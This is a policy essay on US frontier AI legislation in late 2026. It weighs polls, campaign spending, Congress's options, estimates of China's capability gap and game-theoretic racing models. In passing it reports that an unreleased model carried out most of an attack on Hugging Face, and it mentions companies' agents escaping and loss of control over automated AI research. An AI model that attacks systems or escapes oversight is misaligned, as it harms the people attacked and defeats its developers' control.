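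Josh Hawley, who wants much stricter rules than Trump does, objected that the companies would write the rules and also gain relief from antitrust law. If Calder and its closest rival each spend $5 billion a year on training just to keep level with each other, an agreement to train half as often would save each of them $2.5 billion without losing either any customers, and they could call it a safety measure. An embedded evaluator could at least see whether the companies spent the savings on safety work. A wait required by law, as Amodei proposed in November, would be better because the companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to comply with it.

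Some people took the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies reply that caution has already hurt them competitively. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were taking similar care. This answers Trump's question fairly well. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but it loses much less if all of them have to slow down, so it can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to go first.

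Amodei told investors about the postponed training run less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, which is odd for a company interested only in its share price. In the same essay he also promoted Claude, perhaps unintentionally, by mentioning that it was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

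The regulatory capture theory fits the October draft, with its unlicensed evaluators and limits on what states could do, much better than it fits a 60-day wait that applies only to much more capable models. Such a wait would burden the leading companies and let those behind them catch up, which is the opposite of what Stigler would expect. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, suggest another way companies could benefit. They doubt that regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers, and think companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

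Employees of the companies have asked for similar things. According to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by the policy researchers Fist and Khan, employees at every American frontier company signed a July letter on pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could hurt. Fist and Khan conclude that the government should prepare to slow automated research but choose measures that would do little damage if the fears proved exaggerated.

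### What voters said

In an Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little about AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The Republican figure matters most for Congress because Trump and most Republican leaders have opposed doing more.

That question is easy to agree with, though, because it mentions no drawbacks and people who think the government has done too little can want different things. One may worry about chatbots' effects on children, another about jobs, and a third about AI agents that hack. Support for "more" is therefore weak evidence of support for licensing models or limiting how fast they improve.

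In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 80% said it should. This is stronger evidence of public support for guardrails than the Annenberg figure, because respondents accepted slower development. But the poll predates the summer's break-ins, and the question did not mention China.

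Mentioning China in a poll question would probably lower support for safety rules, by an amount that depends on the wording. People asked whether to keep safety rules "even if China takes the lead" have to accept the disputed premise that the rules would give China the lead, while people asked whether American companies should have to test their models before release hear nothing about China. Both questions are about the same law, so a politician who quotes either result ought to quote the question too.

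More than half of voters in NBC's November exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. The result is better evidence of how much AI mattered than of what voters wanted. The question combined two issues, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could have given this answer without having an opinion about rogue agents. A voter who wanted more data centres could also have given it.

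### Campaign money

Opponents of strict rules organised first. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who prefer one light national framework to differing state laws. Brockman has since signed the Accord and helped write OpenAI's call for limits. These positions are consistent if he wants companies to agree on limits among themselves, but they are hard to reconcile with support for the kind of law Amodei proposes.

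On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI guardrails. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded the group. Months later, Anthropic's own staff circulated a weak bill.

Meta put $65 million into its midterm effort and then withdrew $25 million, the reporter Teddy Schleifer revealed in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Companies rarely take back political money, and Mowshowitz sees the withdrawal as a sign that power was shifting towards supporters of regulation. He may be right, but Meta could also have decided that the races it cared about were already lost. Either way, the sums these groups announce are a poor guide to what they spend.

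It is hard to tell how much this money affected the results. Democrats won so widely that many of their candidates would have won without help from either side, and voters angry about prices or Trump elected Democrats who happened to favour AI rules.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House from January, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They can bring any of the frontier bills to a vote in the House. The four Republicans they need to end debate in the Senate may be within reach. Overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes, and only a very popular bill gets that many. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously in 2025, but stopping a bill is much easier than agreeing on one.

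The bill to put CAISI into law is the most likely to pass, since it already has support from both parties and places no requirements on companies. Congress could also raise the center's budget through the annual spending bills, which Trump would find awkward to veto because much of the government shuts down without them. Incident reporting is the next most likely to pass, since Republicans such as Nathaniel Moran have sponsored it and it wouldn't delay releases.

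Licensing and limits on the growth of capabilities look out of reach while Trump is president. Democrats could try to use a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, but Senate rules bar measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and Trump could also veto the bill. Their better chance is to attach modest rules to the defence bill. Amodei's November principles would probably have to wait for another president, except for those that companies adopt voluntarily.

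Committee chairs in the new majority can subpoena companies and officials, and Trump can't veto a subpoena. A House committee could demand the records of the attack on OpenAI's network, which METR's review left out. Democrats seem eager to begin. On election night, Massachusetts senator Ed Markey wrote that "They are going to need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

Democrats can also refuse to override state laws, which may be their most important power. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic wanted to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to pass a preemption bill. From January, any such bill would have to get through a Democratic House. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Eight states have already asked a court to bar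 OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

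## Whether guardrails would cost the United States its lead

Any frontier AI bill the new Congress takes up will again face the argument that regulation would weaken the US lead over China. David Sacks made the usual version of this argument in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, topped a popular ranking of coding models within hours of its launch. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

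The argument works only if four things are true:

- being ahead of China in AI matters greatly to American security;
- the lead is small enough to lose;
- the proposed rules would slow American developers by a meaningful part of that lead;
- China would not slow down too.

There is fairly good evidence that the US lead is valuable and small. Whether guardrails would eliminate it depends almost entirely on which ones Congress passes.

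### What the lead is worth

Hacking is the clearest case. In July, American and British government testers asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It scored an average of 32.2% and never gained full control of a target, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases. The testers also had models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. NIST (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, though nobody was defending the simulated network.

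A government whose companies have the better AI model can find and fix security vulnerabilities in its own systems before a rival finds them, or exploit vulnerabilities in someone else's. A lead of a few months is valuable for this, provided someone spends those months patching.

The case is weaker for most other uses. Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and the armed forces want it for attack and defence. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said Beijing's goal isn't artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. If national strength comes mainly from using AI widely, the country with the best model won't necessarily win, and rules on a handful of frontier developers would have little effect on the competition.

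Chinese AI models are already widely used. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that seven of the ten models developers used most in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese models with downloadable weights. The count was done by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. American companies earn most of the money, since closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter in mid-2025.

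Being at the frontier matters most if AI soon does most AI research. A country a few months ahead might then gain a permanent lead, and many people who make the race argument expect something like this. But developers are also most likely to lose control of their systems when AI research is automated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and would encourage secrecy that stops the public from debating the risks. Anyone who believes a small lead could be decisive has a strong reason to want one, and an equally strong reason to use part of it to proceed more carefully.

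### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has published the most careful official estimates. It gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(capability − difficulty)). It then finds the scores that best fit the actual results, which lets it compare models on a single scale even though some tests are much harder than others.

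In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

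DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the companies and the government chose different tests. On one high-school mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model got 96% and GPT-5.5 got 99%, but that test can't separate models that have nearly mastered it. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, but nobody could have trained on PortBench. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick them to favor American companies.

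The gap was smaller by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which a Beijing company released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall and a Claude model from February in hacking. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Its developer had claimed it matched much newer Claude models. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI no longer published such reports.

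Epoch AI, a private research group, continues to measure the gap between American and Chinese models with an index that combines many tests. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones and finds an average gap of four months. This comparison is slightly different, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, but the best open models of the year were mostly Chinese.

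The gap in hacking looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's method to hacking tests alone, using the newer GLM-5.3. The British government's testers estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

Mozilla estimated the gap between open and closed models from the length of the tasks they can finish. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, records how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Mozilla's calculation, open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

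The gap looks smallest when measured as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were 3% behind American ones in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The estimate came from a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).

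| Comparison | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, a similar set of tests | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Best Chinese against best American models, combined index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight against best closed models, combined index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
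| GLM-5.3, hacking tests only | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open against closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, days since a closed model got the same score | December 2026 | 93 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score on one benchmark | September 2026 | 3% |

The percentages are the least useful of these measures. A three-point gap near the top of a test can separate two very different models, and nobody can convert it into a length of time. The gap can also change sharply within months. In September, the best open model trailed the leader by three points on the index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and American developers had released new models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under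 threat* in Tom's Hardware.

Estimates of the American lead in months depend on timing, because the gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows when an American company does. They also cover only models that outsiders can use. American companies hold strong models back for weeks or months, and an unreleased one carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so their true lead is probably larger than the published estimates. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but outsiders know little about those models.

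This evidence suggests that China is four to eight months behind in general ability, and possibly as little as three, which is close enough that the United States could lose its lead. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 15 months, around the end of 2027.

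The events of the autumn make it less likely that guardrails would cost the United States its lead. Restrictions on renting American chips abroad have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap could reach nine months if American companies also stop others from copying their models.

Spending on computing power predicts a company's future progress better than any test, because it determines how many experiments the company can run. Epoch AI calculates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Chinese companies nonetheless remain only months behind, which is impressive and needs explaining.

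In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, concludes that China's other supposed advantages would not matter much during a period of deliberate slowing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power is no help without chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers also pay about an eighth of what the leading American ones do.

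### Copying American models

A likelier explanation is that Chinese developers learn from American models. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a company skip some of the expensive experiments used to develop the original. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe distillation accounts for much of China's progress, and that several leading Chinese developers deny this.

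Public evidence suggests that some Chinese labs distill American models. Mowshowitz says in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that the model often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Claude. It could have picked up some of this from Claude's text on the internet, but Mowshowitz would be very surprised if Z.ai hadn't distilled heavily from Claude. He adds that distilled models do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so the gap between Chinese and American models may be larger than published results show. The Decoder suggests distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. American companies block much hacking work in the models they sell, which probably leaves less to copy.

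If copying matters this much, it weakens the race argument. Suppose a Chinese company needs five months to reproduce an American model after its release. A review that delays the release by 30 days also delays the copy by 30 days, so the gap stays at five months. A company that relies on copying can't easily overtake the one it copies just because that company slows down. The complaint that China steals American models therefore doesn't fit well with the warning that China will race past if Americans pause.

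Opponents of guardrails can reply that Chinese developers do original work as well as copy. DeepSeek is moving its software onto Huawei's chips, and its researchers have published techniques that others use. American companies are also getting better at blocking distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and they are reportedly affecting DeepSeek. The better these defences work, the more Chinese progress will depend on Chinese research, which an American review wouldn't slow.

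Because models can be copied, some guardrails also help protect the lead. A spy who stole the weights of the best American model would erase a six-month lead in a day, which no safety review could do. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report such a theft within 72 hours, and Anthropic's draft bill goes further on company security. Neither provision would delay a release by much, if at all, so even a senator who cares only about beating China has reason to support both.

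### How much time the rules would cost

Most of the 2026 bills and proposals limit either when a company may sell a model or when it may use the model to build the next one. Which of these a rule delays matters more to the US lead than how long the delay lasts.

| Rule | Delay before selling a model | Delay before using it to build the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits | None | None |
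| 30-day review, as in Trump's June order | Up to 30 days | None under the order itself |
| Warner's Senate bill | At least 45 days | None |
| Gottheimer's House bill | 30 to 60 days | None |
| Amodei's proposed wait | None | About 60 to 90 days |
| SAFE AI Act | Until testing ends | Until testing ends |

Calder, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, might finish a model on 1 March and expect to finish its successor on 1 September. A 30-day review would delay the first model's sale until 31 March. Calder's researchers would still use the model from 1 March, so the successor would be ready on 1 September and go on sale on 1 October. Every later model would also go on sale 30 days late, but the delays wouldn't add up. After ten models, Calder would be only a month behind in sales and not behind in research. It would lose a month of sales on each model, which could be a lot of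 money, but that loss wouldn't help China's military.

This depends on the researchers keeping access. The framework that officials showed companies in August gives staff only limited access to a model during its review. Under a strict version of that rule, Calder could lose up to 60 days of research in a year with two models.

The race argument is correct that a 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model in research adds up. With two models a year, Calder would wait 120 to 180 days, or about four to six months. If all work on the successor stopped during each wait, Calder would lose that much time every year, and a lead of four to eight months would last between eight months and two years.

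But the work wouldn't stop, because the researchers could carry on with the older model. In the earlier example, each new model cut the time needed to build the next one by 30%. In 90 days with the old model, Calder would get through work that would have taken 63 days with the new one, so the wait would set it back 27 days. A 60-day wait would set it back 18. With two waits a year, Calder would lose 36 to 54 days annually, and it would take four to six years to use up a seven-month lead. If each new model instead cut the time by 70%, two 90-day waits would set Calder back 126 days, or just over four months. The more research AI does, the longer the delay, but the danger the wait is supposed to prevent also grows. Amodei would also apply the wait only to much more capable models, and many new releases are smaller improvements.

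Existing law has caused only slight delays so far. Since California's law took effect in January, Anthropic alone has released at least six models, including three versions of Claude Fable. Nothing suggests that publishing a safety framework slowed any of them. Illinois's audits, the most demanding state requirement, are still untested. The June export controls and the voluntary pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed developers more than any state law has.

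The European Union has a longer record, but it mostly concerns privacy law. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to most Europeans only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked questions. Italy's regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks that spring. These delays annoyed European customers but did not slow research in California. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's main requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4%. Outsiders have called that estimate too low. It covers products such as hiring software, so it is little help in estimating costs for frontier models.

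Money is unlikely to be the problem for a frontier developer. If Calder hired 50 people at $500,000 each to write reports and work with auditors, it would pay $25 million a year, or half a percent of the $5 billion it spends on AI annually. The same team would bankrupt a startup with $20 million in revenue, which is why nearly all the frontier bills have a size threshold.

### China's rules and its position on slowing

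China already regulates its AI companies, contrary to claims that it won't. It has regulated chatbots more heavily than the United States since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company offering such a service to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are supposed to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them about forbidden political content. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

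China's pre-release checks delay AI products. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Chinese developers have spent the past three years under a system that Adam Thierer and other American critics would certainly call licensing. Over much the same period they have closed part of the gap with the United States, so checks before release evidently don't stop an industry from catching up.

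The comparison has limits because the Chinese rules are mainly about political control and public services, and they exempt research and internal use. A developer can train what it likes and use the model privately. Catastrophic risk has had less attention. A framework that a government-backed standards committee published in 2025 lists loss of control among the dangers of AI, but it is voluntary. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. So the defenders of the race argument are right that Chinese law doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow.

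Whether Beijing would agree to such limits is unclear. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both governments expressed concern about AI's risks in September, but Trump's refusal to cooperate and the Global Times's hostile response to Amodei's essay aren't encouraging. Still, if Beijing wants AI mostly for factories and hospitals, as Chan describes, it has less to lose from a limit on superintelligence than a government that has promised to dominate the technology.

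The pessimists' case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this argument and objects that the dilemma requires racing alone to be better than a joint slowdown. That may be false if racing makes a disaster more likely and the disaster would also ruin the racer. Each side would then prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and the problem would be whether they could trust each other. The paper also argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so American officials can't assume that China's speed is fixed.

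### The racing model

The standard mathematical treatment of an AI race is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, several developers race to build transformative AI first. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows, so a level of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster.

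Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At 0, a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.2. The runner-up could then win only by going below 0.1, which would be worth at most 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 0.1, so the runner-up gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to it, more than the 0.25 it would get from losing,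 so it would lower its safety level to win.

With a lead of 0.4 instead, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken. Close competition is dangerous because the leader can't be careful without falling behind. Amodei makes the same point in a passage Qian quotes: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead".

Supporters of the race argument can cite this result, but it also supports guardrails, because an American developer's closest rival is usually another American company. Suppose two American developers are 0.05 apart in capability, a Chinese one is 0.3 behind the leader, and enmity is 0.5 between each pair. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. If a law requires both American companies to choose at least 0.6, neither can go lower to beat the other. The Chinese developer could win only by going below 0.3, which would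 be worth no more to it than letting the American leader win. Safety therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the American leader stays ahead.

Under a stricter law, the United States would lose the race. With one American developer, one Chinese developer, a lead of 0.1 and a law that demands complete safety, the Chinese developer wins with a safety level just under 0.9. The American side might still be better off. At an enmity of 0.5, a careful Chinese victory is worth 0.45 to it, while a reckless American victory is worth 0.2. At an enmity of 0.9, the Chinese victory is worth 0.09 and the American one 0.11. In this example the switch comes at about 0.87. The race argument is therefore a reason to reject even the strictest rule only for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe that harms everyone. Some people do think so, and this is probably the deepest disagreement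 in the debate.

All these results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the race has one finish line and one winner, that any added safety slows development, that developers choose once and can't react, and that nobody can copy others or make an enforceable agreement. The assumption about speed is false for a review that lets research continue, or for turning on monitoring software that a company already has.

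The policy advice depends on the assumptions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows when developers know more about one another's capabilities, because a runner-up who knows it is close has a reason to take risks. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The second result seems more relevant to an agreement between governments, which would have to last for years. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the careless developer suffers the setback. Regulation then helps only when cutting corners benefits the developer but harms society, and in other conditions it can hold back useful risk-taking.

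*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is modest evidence, because players in a laboratory game aren't companies or governments. If the result carries over, the developers most tempted to cut corners are the ones behind, in both China and the United States, and a leader who slows slightly without giving up the lead does little to tempt them further.

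### The best replies to the case for guardrails

The most practical reply from supporters of the race argument is that some guardrails are useful only for a limited time. A rule that keeps a dangerous American hacking model away from criminals works only until a Chinese company releases an equally good one for anyone to download. Present estimates put that delay at four to seven months. CAISI notes that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. This is a serious objection to rules about misuse, though people defending against attacks can use those months to patch their systems. It doesn't apply to rules about a company's own agents escaping, since Chinese models don't affect whether OpenAI monitors its tests.

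Uncertainty about the size of the US lead also helps opponents of guardrails. A rule that delays US developers by four months a year would be tolerable if the lead is eight months but disastrous if it is three, and the public can't tell which is true. Opponents can also argue that a delay of the same length now leaves a developer further behind in ability, because models are improving faster. If AI soon speeds up its own development, this effect would grow, and estimates based on today's pace could be out of date before a bill takes effect.

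They also worry that review periods will get longer. A 30-day review can become 60 days when the agency lacks staff, and under Amodei's proposal the regulator could extend the wait. Congress could address most of this by setting a fixed maximum in law and letting a company go ahead if the government misses the deadline, as OpenAI has suggested for testing. A regulator with a tiny budget would then miss many deadlines, and companies would go ahead without a finished review, which would reduce safety but not slow them down.

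None of these replies defeats the case for incident reporting, security rules or a short review before release, which would take little or no research time. They are much stronger against long waits and limits on growth, especially if the United States imposes them and China doesn't. Even there, their defenders rarely say how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that the United States should first use chip controls and measures against copying to get further ahead, and could then slow down, but without a target nobody can tell when it has reached that point.

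Congress could pass a law that sets the wait at 90 days while China is more than six months behind and shortens it automatically as the gap closes. The law would need an official measure of the gap that companies and politicians couldn't easily manipulate. CAISI has already built one but would have to start publishing it again.
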